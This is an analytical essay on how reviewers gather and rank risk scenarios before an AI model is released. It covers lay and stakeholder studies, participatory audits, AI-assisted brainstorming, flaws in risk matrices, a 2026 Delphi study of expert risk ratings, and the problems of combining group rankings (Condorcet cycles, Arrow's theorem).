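*My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) is the best-documented attempt to have laypeople write scenarios about chatbots. The researchers recruited 135 people in the United States through an online panel and asked each to write a short story of at least 1,000 characters about the future effects of personal chatbots, good or bad. The writers of the best tenth received a $2 bonus. The researchers removed 15 off-topic stories, and 14 participants withdrew after the researchers told them their stories appeared to be AI-generated, which left 106 stories.

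In 51 of the stories, chatbots played everyday roles such as personal assistant, dating adviser or diet coach. Another 21 stories were about business, 15 about creative work, nine about medicine and six about education. Only three were about the law, one about science and two about politics, even though manipulation of large populations is one of the four risks that the Code of Practice requires companies to assess.

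The range of harms was wider. Harm to individuals appeared in 40 stories and harm to society in 26. Participants wrote about lost jobs, loneliness, cheating, misinformation and breaches of privacy. One predicted that the birth rate would fall because people would spend so much time alone with chatbots, and another thought people would give up religion. When many risks on a list were each mentioned by only one person, Good-Turing reasoning suggests that more participants would have added new risks.

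Each person wrote only one story, so these counts show what came to mind first. Someone who wrote about a dating adviser might also have had plenty to say about elections. Before they began, participants also read a description of chatbots' limitations, including inaccuracy, bias and threats to privacy, which may have prompted some of the topics. The results are best read as a warning that people tend to think first of their own daily lives.

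The scenarios also seem to depend on who writes them. White participants described undesirable effects in 59 per cent of their stories and other participants in 44 per cent. Kieslich and colleagues call this comparison exploratory because the sample was small. In their earlier study of AI in the news, *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), different stakeholder groups also foresaw different kinds of effects. Such differences are a reason to collect scenarios from several groups separately and compare the lists, rather than to conclude that one group is more perceptive.

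Li and colleagues have since studied a much larger sample. They wrote 24 scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, drawing on publicly reported incidents. In one, someone is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks Waso for recipes. Eight specialists checked which failure each scenario illustrated, and 960 Americans then answered questions about the scenarios.

Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts. They were often unaware of failures that stem from the developer's choices, such as how it collects and uses data. A list written by laypeople is therefore likely to cover problems with a model's answers better than problems with how the company developed it. People who have worked on training data could fill that gap.

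### Workshops in which non-experts audit AI

Laypeople can notice more when they examine a particular product. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston, 2026) describes workshops in which people with no expertise in AI looked at two predictive health applications and discussed how these might affect people. The participants named some effects that do not appear in specialists' current catalogues of AI harms.

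The participants had more difficulty saying how to measure these effects. According to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications*, they responded well to step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier measurements. This suggests that in a pre-deployment review, it would make sense for stakeholders to describe the harm and for testers to help them find a way to measure it.

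But a health application has a known purpose and known patients, unlike an unreleased language model. Improving on a catalogue is also fairly easy, because catalogues cover AI in general. A specialist who spent an afternoon with the same two applications might also have found risks that they miss.

Other researchers have found similar strengths in users. *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, a methods paper from the same project by O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson, cites several case studies in which users found harms that formal tests had missed. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), which describes work with educators in Hawai'i, points to earlier workshops in which participants noticed stereotypes of non-Western cultures and a lack of disabled people in AI-generated images. Someone from the group pictured can immediately spot a misrepresentation that a tester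 from elsewhere may miss.

It is harder to show that such workshops improve on a good technical audit. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), 16 people from a single conference had half an hour to analyse four imaginary AI systems modelled on real ones. The researchers found the approach promising, but they had no technical audit of the same systems to compare it with, and they say they cannot show that it finds harms technical audits miss.

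Researchers could test this by giving the same model to 20 specialists and 20 people from an affected community and asking each group to write scenarios separately. Judges who don't know who wrote each scenario would then count the serious risks that only one group found. Both groups would need the same amount of time, since a group with more time might find more risks for that reason alone.

Users are also likely to miss some harms to themselves. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits mainly find harms that people experience as unpleasant and can report, and can miss harms that grow out of how someone interacts with a chatbot that adapts to them. The student with the companion app may enjoy every conversation. Her old friends, who have stopped hearing from her, might notice a problem sooner, so a group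 looking for this kind of harm should include people like them.

However good the participants are, there won't be enough of them to cover every risk. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) notes that no fixed pool of auditors can cover everything people might type into a generative system. Inventing harmful requests is also more burdensome than reviewing examples someone else has supplied.

### Brainstorming with AI

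Reviewers can ask AI to supply some of those examples. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 participants for *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, and provided an AI assistant in half of the workshops. Some teams considered a companion chatbot and others a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant.

Teams with the assistant produced 48 per cent more ideas about the chatbot than teams without it, but most of the extra ideas were benefits and remedies. They listed 20 per cent more risks for the chatbot (96 against 80) and only slightly more for the kidney system (46 against 42). Independent raters thought the assisted teams' chatbot risks were more plausible and more severe, but no more novel.

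The assistant's suggestions mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do, while people thought more about society and the long term. Fröhling and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their raters judged most of the simulated risks to be systemic, but often far fewer of the risks people had suggested. The 84 brainstorming participants named no political or economic risks.

The instructions probably explain much of this difference. Fröhling and colleagues told the simulated participants to finish with effects on markets, public safety or society at large. Govers and colleagues asked their teams to look for risks a developer could address. A reviewer who wants both kinds of risk should ask for both, whether the participants are human or simulated.

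Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, tried to make simulated participants less alike. They began with a few roles, such as developer, user and regulator. A language model playing each role suggested other people whom a companion chatbot might affect, and these became new roles. The researchers then linked the roles in a network so that each could build on the risks its neighbours raised. A simulated parent suggested unhealthy reliance on the chatbot as a risk, and a simulated pharmacist suggested misread instructions for medicines.

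For comparison, 45 AI practitioners listed 244 risks in eight workshops. Only 108 of these, or 44 per cent, matched a risk from the simulations. By capture-recapture reasoning, the simulations found roughly 44 per cent of all the risks that could be found. The true share may be lower, because language models learn from what people write, and the practitioners, all of them graduates, may have read much of the same material, which would increase the overlap.

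The same researchers also tested whether simulated risks help real people identify risks. They divided 40 young chatbot users, most of them from non-Western backgrounds, into 11 teams. Six teams first read a report of risks from the simulation, and the other five read one of risks from the practitioners. The teams that read the simulated risks named 21.1 risks each on average, compared with 15.6 for the others.

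Both sets of teams listed 5.2 immediate consequences on average. The whole difference came from later consequences, which people usually find harder to imagine. Teams that had read the simulated risks also named an average of 3.5 failures or limitations of the AI system, compared with none for the other teams, but named slightly fewer risks to privacy and security.

This is encouraging, but with only 11 teams, a couple of talkative teams could make a large difference. Every team started with a list, so the experiment can't show whether the simulated list helped teams think of more risks or the practitioners' list led them to think of fewer. A higher number of added risks per team also doesn't prove better coverage, because the teams may all have added the same ones.

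Giving everyone the same starting list also makes it harder to estimate what is missing. If two groups have both read that a chatbot can misread instructions for medicines, finding that scenario on both their lists doesn't help estimate how many others they missed. The groups should write their own scenarios first and see the AI's suggestions only after the organisers have counted the overlap. This would probably suit the participants too. One participant who worked with Govers and colleagues said nobody in the team wanted to use the assistant before coming up with their own ideas.

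Zhou and colleagues warn against using simulated stakeholders as a substitute for real ones, and say that nobody should submit the results to an auditor or regulator as evidence of what stakeholders think. Simulating a pharmacist can remind the organisers to invite one, but it can't provide a first-hand account of recent problems at a pharmacy.

### Predicted risks and recorded incidents

A more direct test is to compare the risks people predicted with the harms that occurred. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) does this with three sources. It takes developers' predictions from a collection of more than 460,000 model cards, the documents that describe models on Hugging Face. Researchers' predictions come from the MIT Risk Repository, which contains 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. The harms come from the AI Incident Database, which then held 869 incidents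 from news reports.

Only 14 per cent of the model cards had a section on risks, and 96 per cent of those sections were exact copies of others. Most kept the template text that asks the developer to fill in the risks. After removing the duplicates, Rao and colleagues had 2,863 distinct risks from 2,672 cards.

Developers wrote mostly about technical limitations, safety problems and bias. Researchers paid more attention to governance, effects on society and threats to people's control over their own lives, but these topics accounted for fewer than 15 per cent of the incidents. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents, but both groups gave them too little space. Rao and colleagues think this is because such harms depend on what people decide to do with a model, which is hard to predict from the model itself.

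If this is right, adding more AI researchers to a stakeholder group won't fix its blind spot. A fraud investigator, someone from a bank's complaints department or someone who has lost money to a cloned voice would be more useful. The finding also supports giving the scenario template a separate part for the actor.

But the incident database is not a fair sample of harm, because journalists are more likely to report a fake video of a politician than a gradual loss of skill among junior accountants. Researchers may have been right about slow damage to society even if it rarely makes the news. Rao and colleagues also used a language model to sort the risks and incidents. When they checked its labels against the Risk Repository's own, many of the errors involved malicious use and misinformation, the categories behind the main result.

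The comparison measured how much of each source fell into each category. It did not check whether anyone had predicted each incident. If developers had correctly predicted voice fraud in a single sentence, the comparison would still show that they had neglected it. For a pre-deployment review, a more useful test would be to take one model's scenario list, wait a year, and see which of the reported problems were on it.

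### Capabilities that nobody foresaw

On one view, stakeholders would always be preparing for the previous model, because even an ideal mix of nurses, fraud investigators and virologists can only work with what they know about AI. A new model may be able to do something that no earlier model could, and nobody will have written a scenario for it. The tool-building that the AI Security Institute first saw in its Zero Energy tests is an example.

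The objection is strongest for harms that depend directly on a new ability and weaker for consequences such as the loss of medication records, which the nurse could describe without knowing how the attack would work. Scenarios that describe the harm but not the method will therefore stay useful longer than those that specify both. Testers can add the method when they know what the model can do.

The organisers can also reopen the list during the review. The team with 24 person-days could plan five tests instead of six and keep four days for anything unexpected. If a model turns out to be unusually good at imitating voices, the organisers could call a few stakeholders that evening and ask who would suffer most. It would be difficult to gather the whole group again that week, but a few short calls could still produce a scenario to test.

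The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which advises public bodies on AI projects, takes a similar approach over a longer period. It tells teams to identify as many scenarios as they can, however unlikely, and to repeat the exercise as the system and its uses change. It also encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with the Government Digital Service. Developers could keep a shared log too, so that scenarios raised in one company's review would be available for the next company's. A log from many organisations would be less likely to omit a scenario because one of them overlooked it.

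By the time reviewers reopen the list after release, someone may already have suffered the harm. Reopening the list works best for problems that start small and that the developer can correct, such as wrong medication doses in a language the testers overlooked. The developer can change a model on its own servers, but it can't recall downloaded copies or undo an epidemic. For harms as large as an epidemic, reviewers need broad tests of what the model can do, including abilities that no scenario mentions, and a developer willing to delay release when the results are unclear.

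For less drastic harms, the problems reported after release give a better estimate of the list's coverage than any workshop can. Suppose users and journalists report 50 distinct problems in the first six months, and 20 of them were on the original list. The list then covered 40 per cent of the reported problems. If most of the other 30 involve fraud, the organisers can invite fraud specialists to the workshop for the next model. This estimate leaves out harms that nobody notices.

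## What it means to rank one scenario above another

A list that covers the risks better is also longer, so the review depends more on the order of the scenarios. A team with time for six tests will run the top six. Even someone ranking the whole list alone needs to know what "higher priority" means. It can mean that a scenario has greater expected harm, that its worst case is worse, that a test would remove more of the uncertainty about it, or that the harm would be more unfair to the people who suffer it.

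### Four meanings of priority

Suppose a nurse has to rank two scenarios. (The numbers are illustrative.) In the dosing scenario, a pharmacy's chat assistant tells parents who speak a rare language to give a toddler an adult dose of fever medicine. This has an 80 per cent chance of happening within a year and would harm 200 children. In the hospital scenario, a criminal gang uses the model to destroy medication records. This has a 1 per cent chance of happening but would harm 5,000 patients.

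Expected harm is the chance of the harm multiplied by its size. It is 160 people for the dosing scenario and 50 for the hospital scenario, so the nurse would rank dosing first.

If she cares most about the worst case, she would put the hospital scenario first. That is reasonable, because doctors can probably treat 200 poisoned children over a year, while 5,000 patients in one week might overwhelm them. But anyone can move a scenario up such a ranking by imagining more victims, so the group would have to agree on how far-fetched a worst case can be.

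The nurse could also ask which test would be more useful. Suppose the 1 per cent is the product of two guesses: a 10 per cent chance that the model can carry out the attack, and a 10 per cent chance that a gang will succeed with it if it can. Suppose also that safeguards work perfectly, and that the developer adds one whenever it expects the safeguard to prevent at least 100 injuries.

A test of the dosing scenario would then probably change nothing, because the developer already expects 160 injuries and will add the safeguard. In the hospital scenario, it expects only 50 and will not add a safeguard without a test. A reliable test would show whether the model can carry out the attack. If it can, the expected harm rises to 10 per cent of 5,000, or 500 people, and the developer adds the safeguard. There is a 10 per cent chance of that result, so the test prevents 50 injuries on average, a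 benefit that decision analysts call the value of information.

The dosing scenario again ranks higher on unfairness. The children are at risk because the developer had little training data in their parents' language, and those parents may also find it harder to complain, whereas the hospital's patients come from every background. Someone could object that the parents chose to use AI and the patients didn't, so even fairness has more than one meaning.

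| Meaning of priority | Dosing scenario | Hospital scenario | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 160 people | 50 people | Dosing |
| Worst case | 200 people | 5,000 people | Hospital |
| Injuries a test would prevent | About 0 | 50 | Hospital |
| Unfairness | Falls on families the developer served badly | Falls on patients of every background | Dosing |

The nurse could honestly rank either scenario first, so if the organisers only ask her which one matters more, they won't know what her answer means.

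When a ranking is used to choose tests, the value of information is the best basis for it, because a test that can't change any decision wastes scarce days. Meßmer and Degeling's four factors for ranking don't include what the auditors would learn. The value of information depends on how bad the harm is and on what the developer would do with the result, which stakeholders rarely know. It would make sense for stakeholders to judge how bad and how unfair each harm would be, and for testers to estimate how likely it is and whether a test could change a decision.

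### Multiplying probability by severity

Meßmer and Degeling reject probability-severity scores as too subjective. These scores also have a mathematical fault that would remain even if everyone agreed on the numbers. Risk matrices have the same fault. They are grids with probability on one side, severity on the other and a priority level in each cell.

The scales from 1 to 5 are ordinal, so a 5 is more than a 4 by an unspecified amount. For example, the five levels of severity could stand for 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people harmed, and the five levels of probability for 0.1, 1, 10, 50 and 90 per cent.

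| Probability | Severity | Score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (10%) | 5 (10,000 people) | 15 | 1,000 people |
| 5 (90%) | 3 (100 people) | 15 | 90 people |
| 5 (90%) | 4 (1,000 people) | 20 | 900 people |
| 2 (1%) | 5 (10,000 people) | 10 | 100 people |

Two of these risks score 15, although one has 11 times the expected harm of the other. The more harmful of the two also has a larger expected harm than the risk that scores 20, and the less harmful has a smaller expected harm than the risk that scores 10. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems with this kind of assessment, including such ties ("range compression") and reversals ("risk inversion").

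The best-known criticism of risk matrices is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (e.g. less than 10 per cent). Two people can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because they have to interpret the categories themselves. Cox concluded that organisations can't allocate resources effectively using the categories alone. This applies to a review team picking six tests, because the team is deciding how to allocate its resources.

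He also found that a matrix can do worse than chance when the more probable risks tend to be less severe. Suppose a matrix calls a risk "low" if its probability is below 50 per cent and it would harm fewer than 50 people, and "medium" if only one of those figures is 50 or more. Suppose also that the percentage and the number of people always add up to 75. A 40 per cent chance of harming 35 people is "low", with an expected harm of 14. A 70 per cent chance of harming 5 people is "medium", with an expected harm of 3.5, and so is a 5 per cent chance of harming 70. Every "medium" risk in this set has a smaller expected harm than every "low" one, so the matrix always ranks a "medium" and a "low" risk in the wrong order, while a coin toss would be right about half the time.

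In real lists, severity rarely falls so neatly as probability rises, but Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof, notes that a matrix can produce ranking errors even when the two are unrelated. Lists of AI risks probably lean towards the problematic pattern, in which likelier harms are less severe, since models give slightly wrong answers every day but have not yet caused an epidemic.

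People also have trouble reading matrices. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a study in which members of the public had to decide which of two risks was numerically worse. Even with a redesigned matrix, whose cells get bigger as the risk increases, they got only 11 of 18 questions right, though the centre counts this as a success.

Krisper recommends replacing matrices with actual quantities. This is good advice when the quantities are available, and rough estimates may be enough. If the chance of harming 10,000 people is between 1 and 20 per cent, the expected harm is between 100 and 2,000 people. Even the low end is more than the 90 people in the table's second row, so the order is clear.

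The advice works less well for deliberate misuse. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods designed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism, because terrorists can look for information and compare possible attacks before choosing one. For example, if a developer announces that it has tested its model against attacks on power stations, a gang may decide to attack hospitals instead. For misuse scenarios, testers can estimate what an attacker could achieve with the model more reliably than they can estimate the likelihood of an attack.

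### A risk register with three identical scores

Proposals for AI companies already use single scores. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could set up a department that checks the company's own controls and reports to the board. The auditors keep a register of risks, typically ranked by likelihood and impact, and use it to decide what to examine.

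Gomez and colleagues give an illustrative register of five risks and don't claim that its ratings are accurate. Three of the risks are rated 15: outsiders using the model for a catastrophic cyberattack, a state stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and the model helping someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other two are a test that misses a dangerous capability, rated 10, and staff misusing an unreleased model, rated 8.

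Still, the scores don't help a team with time to examine only one of the three risks choose between them. The register has no separate columns for likelihood and impact, so a reader can't tell whether a 15 means 3 × 5 or 5 × 3. The scores also don't show that the risks call for very different work. Testers would examine the cyberattack by letting the model attack a simulated network, but they would examine the theft by testing the company's security, perhaps without ever using the model. Theft can also lead to other harms, such as a cyberattack by a state that has the weights, so the register may count part of the same harm twice.

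### Coarse levels

Coarse levels such as "high" and "normal" avoid false precision, because nobody has to claim that one scenario deserves a 15 and another a 16. People can often agree that a harm is serious even when they couldn't defend a probability of 10 per cent.

The drawback of priority levels is that they leave many ties. If a group gives 25 of its 60 scenarios high priority and the other 35 a lower priority, the ranking orders 875 of the 1,770 possible pairs, but none of the 300 pairs within the high group. A team that can test only six scenarios then has 177,100 ways to choose them from that group.

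More levels would reduce the number of ties but again suggest more precision than the rankings have. A better way is for testers to set aside the scenarios in the high group for which no plausible result would change the developer's plans. If 12 remain, the stakeholders could pick six that cover different kinds of harm, or draw lots. Drawing lots avoids ranking scenarios that nobody can tell apart, and it makes it harder for a developer to prepare its model for the tests it expects.

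### The 2026 Delphi study

Another way to avoid false precision is to let each person spread their judgement over several levels. Saeri, Graham and colleagues did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the largest of the ranking exercises discussed here. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

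The 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. They considered 24 categories of risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository in three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. Each expert rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

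For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy. "Substantial" could mean up to 99 deaths, "severe" up to a million, and "catastrophic" more than a million. Losses of $100 billion or more also counted as catastrophic, as did the worldwide collapse of democracy.

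The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would add no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under the first assumption.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
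| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, the experts rated every risk less severe on average, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent, three at 12 per cent (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two at 11 per cent (inequality, and concentration of power). No risk fell below 5 per cent.

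The order depends on what people assume about safeguards. The chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell to 7 per cent, while environmental harm, which isn't among the five most severe risks in the table, tied with the two most dangerous risks. A group that ranks scenarios for a model should decide whether to imagine the model with or without its safeguards.

### How much the experts agreed

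The intervals in the table show how far the averages might shift with another sample of similar experts, not how far the experts disagreed with each other. Saeri and colleagues report that the typical estimate of harm was around "substantial", but that experts differed sharply on the chance of catastrophe. For governance failure, one expert put that chance at 40 per cent, while the average was about 14 per cent. Experts disagreed more about risks without a track record, such as AI pursuing its own goals, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime.

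Some experts changed their answers between rounds. One wrote that reading the comments had persuaded them that competition could lead to quite severe harm. Another kept their estimates for overreliance on AI, citing lawyers who had submitted briefs containing invented cases. Saeri and colleagues publish such comments and the final estimates, but don't report how far the average severity moved from round to round, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the discussion brought the experts closer together. Someone could work it out from the public data.

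The differences among the top five risks are too small to mean much. Their average ratings differ by at most 0.05 points. Between 68 and 120 experts rated each risk, and the groups were partly different. If people who study weapons are more pessimistic than people who study false information, weapons will rank higher for that reason alone.

Average severity has the same fault as the scores from 1 to 5. A risk certain to cause "substantial" harm averages 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic, even though the second could kill over a million people. Ranking by the chance of catastrophe is more informative and gives a different order, with concentration of power ahead of competitive dynamics.

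But "catastrophic" covers very different events. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would reach the catastrophic level, even in a future that was going well overall. Another considered AI scams already catastrophic. The 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a million deaths.

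The experts also had no agreed baseline for measuring harm. One gave the example of a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so that they miss out on transplants. The harm could be counted as all the resulting deaths, or only those beyond what would have happened with the most likely alternative. Vasco Grilo, who commented on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a post announcing the study, wondered whether the estimates would change much if they covered every source of risk instead of only AI. If not, some of the estimates may reflect other sources of risk more than AI. In a pre-deployment review, the group should ask how much harm the new model would add.

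Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Specialists often give extreme outcomes a higher probability than skilled forecasters do, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. Most of the experts (79 per cent) came from Europe or North America.

The study also asked all 272 experts, whatever their specialism, to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by concentration of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have considered factors the severity scale doesn't capture, or that some risks outside their own field came to mind more easily. Either way, the same panel ranked the risks differently when asked a different question.

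### From broad categories to one model's scenarios

The study is good evidence that many specialists take a wide range of AI risks seriously, including slow social ones that most developers' frameworks leave out. Organisers could use it to check a list of scenarios for gaps. For example, if a group has written 20 scenarios about false information and none about concentration of power, the study gives them a reason to ask why.

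Reviewers can't use the experts' ranking to put two scenarios for one model in order. The experts estimated the harm from all AI over five years, whereas a review concerns the harm one model would add. Their categories are also very broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a state's autonomous weapons programme and one person misusing an ordinary AI tool, and a model might be useless for the first but dangerous for the second. Overreliance ranked low, but it includes trusting a chatbot in a medical emergency, which could easily be the most urgent scenario for a model that gives confident medical advice. No test of a model can measure competitive dynamics, which depend on how companies and governments behave.

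A study of this kind also goes out of date. The experts finished their last round a year before GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network on every run. Some of the experts would probably answer differently about cyberattacks today.

### Revising the ranking after a test

A ranking made before testing relies on guesses about what the model can do, and tests replace some of those guesses with evidence. In the hospital scenario, the chance that the model could carry out the attack was 10 per cent. Suppose a test detects this ability 80 per cent of the time when it is present and never gives a false positive. If the model succeeds, the expected harm rises from 50 people to 500, which exceeds the 160 in the dosing scenario. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2 per cent, and the expected harm falls to 11 people.

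The quality of the test makes a large difference. If hurried testers had only a 20 per cent chance of finding the ability, failing to find it would lower the expected harm from 50 people to 41, and the scenario should keep roughly the same rank.

A test result can also change the ranking of scenarios that nobody has tested. A model that breaks into a simulated hospital can probably break into an electricity company too. A result can also make a scenario a higher priority for safeguards but a lower priority for further testing. Once the model has destroyed the medication records on every attempt, the expected harm is at its highest, but repeating the test would teach the reviewers almost nothing. The developer should put that scenario first for safeguards, and the testers should spend their remaining days on something else.

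The review therefore needs a rule for revising the ranking. The group should agree on this rule, including when to revisit the ranking, before testing starts, as with the thresholds for passing a test. The team of six can run three tests in the first two of its four working days and three in the last two, so the second evening is the natural time to revisit the ranking. The group might decide that if the model has succeeded at any attack by then, the most harmful untested attack will replace the lowest-ranked of the three remaining scenarios.

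The rule also has to specify who can change the order. Testers should be able to move a scenario up at once, since waiting for a meeting could use up the days they have left. Moving one down is riskier, because a test may miss a problem only because the testers didn't try hard enough. It would be reasonable to require the agreement of at least one stakeholder from outside the company and a written estimate of how likely the test was to find the problem. The reviewers should keep the old ranking next to the new one, with the reason for each change.

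Finally, the rule should set how long a result counts. Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date quickly, as people discover new ways round its safeguards, while findings about a company's governance last longer. A reviewer could reasonably keep last year's finding about who has the authority to stop a release, but should treat one about hacking as little more than a starting guess for the new model. In their example register, the date of the last assessment is blank for the risk that a model helps someone develop weapons, even though that risk is rated 15 with a rising trend. In a real register, the blank would be a good reason to test that risk before the others rated 15.

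## Combining the rankings of groups that disagree

Even when a review team agrees on what priority means and when to revise the ranking, stakeholders may rank the same scenarios differently. The team then needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several rankings into one, such as counting votes or letting the chairperson decide. The choice of rule can determine which scenarios the testers examine, even if every stakeholder's ranking stays the same.

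### Three groups and no majority

Suppose a team has time for one more test, and three groups rank three scenarios about a hospital. In scenario A, criminals use the model to destroy the medication records. In scenario B, a chat assistant reveals one patient's diagnosis to another. In scenario C, a tool that summarises notes for the next shift leaves out an allergy.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
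|---|---|---|---|
| Security experts | A | B | C |
| Patients | B | C | A |
| Health workers | C | A | B |

The groups could vote on two scenarios at a time. Security experts and health workers prefer A to B, so A wins two to one. Security experts and patients prefer B to C, and patients and health workers prefer C to A. Each scenario wins one comparison and loses one, so the results form a cycle. The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

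Points don't help either. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, all three scenarios get three points.

If the chairperson calls only two votes, their order decides the outcome. When the groups start with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. When they start with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. The scenario left out of the first vote always wins, so a developer who chairs the meeting and would rather not test C could save A for the second vote. The choice of which groups to invite also affects the result. Under the points system, adding a second group of security experts with the same ranking as the first would give A five points, B four and C three.

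If three groups ranked three scenarios at random, they would produce a cycle one time in 18. Real groups share some concerns, which makes cycles rarer, but a list of 60 scenarios contains 34,220 sets of three, so a few cycles are likely.

Most cycles, in which scenario A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A, won't affect which scenarios are tested. A team with time for six tests only needs to know which six to run, so if A, B and C are all clearly among them, it can test all three. A cycle matters only at the cut-off, for example when the three scenarios compete for the last place. The testers could then choose the scenario whose result is most likely to change a decision, or draw lots.

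### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no aggregation rule can avoid all such problems. He considered rules that produce a complete group ranking, without cycles, from any set of individual rankings of three or more options. He also set three conditions that seem hard to object to:

- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put a third.
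- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

Arrow showed that no rule meets all these requirements. Majority votes on pairs can end in a cycle, as they did at the hospital. Scoring by points always produces a ranking, sometimes with ties, but it breaks the second requirement.

Suppose three of five groups rank scenario A above scenario B and the other two rank B above A, so A is ahead. Then someone adds scenario C, which the first three groups put last and the other two put between B and A. If first place earns two points, second place one and last place none, A has six points and B has seven. B has overtaken A, although no group changed its mind about those two. Someone who wants B tested could therefore propose C just to raise B's rank.

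Groups could cheat by ranking dishonestly. Suppose, with the same numbers, that the two groups that favour B think C is the least important scenario. If they rank honestly, A wins by eight points to seven. If they pretend that A is the least important, B wins. Closing the list before anyone ranks it prevents people from adding scenarios for tactical reasons, but it doesn't prevent dishonest ranking. One safeguard is to have groups rank separately, before they see each other's answers.

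The theorem shows that every rule fails for some sets of rankings, but this doesn't make every group ranking arbitrary. If all the groups rank the medication records first, any sensible rule will too. The theorem also gives no reason to leave the choice to the developer's experts, because experts who disagree have the same problem. Letting one person decide avoids the problem only by giving up the third condition.

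Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings, which don't show how much worse one risk is than another. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (Susel, Lasley and colleagues, 2016) notes this limit, which the US Department of Homeland Security met when it had to compare threats as different as terrorism and agricultural pests. If groups instead estimate the number and severity of injuries, reviewers can add up the estimates, which the theorem doesn't rule out. But the groups would then have to agree on a common scale, and patients and health workers may disagree about how many revealed diagnoses are as bad as one severe allergic reaction.

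### A harm that only one group ranks first

In scenario D, the hospital's telephone agent cuts off callers who stammer because it mistakes their pauses for the end of the call. A small fourth group, people who stammer, ranks the scenarios D, A, B, C. The other three groups keep their old order and put D last, which may only mean that they have never had this problem. With four scenarios, a first place now earns three points, a second place two and a third place one.

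| Scenario | Points from the three larger groups | Points from people who stammer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 3 |

D comes last by a wide margin, and averaging the ranks would give the same order. The fourth group, people who stammer, affects the result only by breaking the tie between A, B and C. Their ranking decides which of the other groups' scenarios comes first, but their own scenario, D, still comes last. They would have even less influence if everyone voted as individuals.

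The combined ranking doesn't show whether dropping D is right. It may be right if callers can easily ring back and reach a person, but it would be a bad mistake if some of them gave up and missed urgent treatment.

A similar worry came up when experts were drafting the EU's Code of Practice. The first draft listed "large-scale" discrimination as a risk, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights organisation, objected that this wording could push discrimination against smaller minorities down the list. The right against discrimination exists mainly to protect minorities.

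One remedy is to reserve some of the tests. A team with six tests could use four on the top scenarios in the combined ranking and give two to groups whose first choice isn't among those four. The drawback, which everyone knows in advance, is that the fifth and sixth scenarios in the combined ranking may go untested. If five groups want the two reserved tests, the organisers can draw lots or have the groups take turns from one release to the next. They also have to settle what counts as a group before anyone ranks the scenarios, or an industry association might split into three to get more chances at a reserved test.

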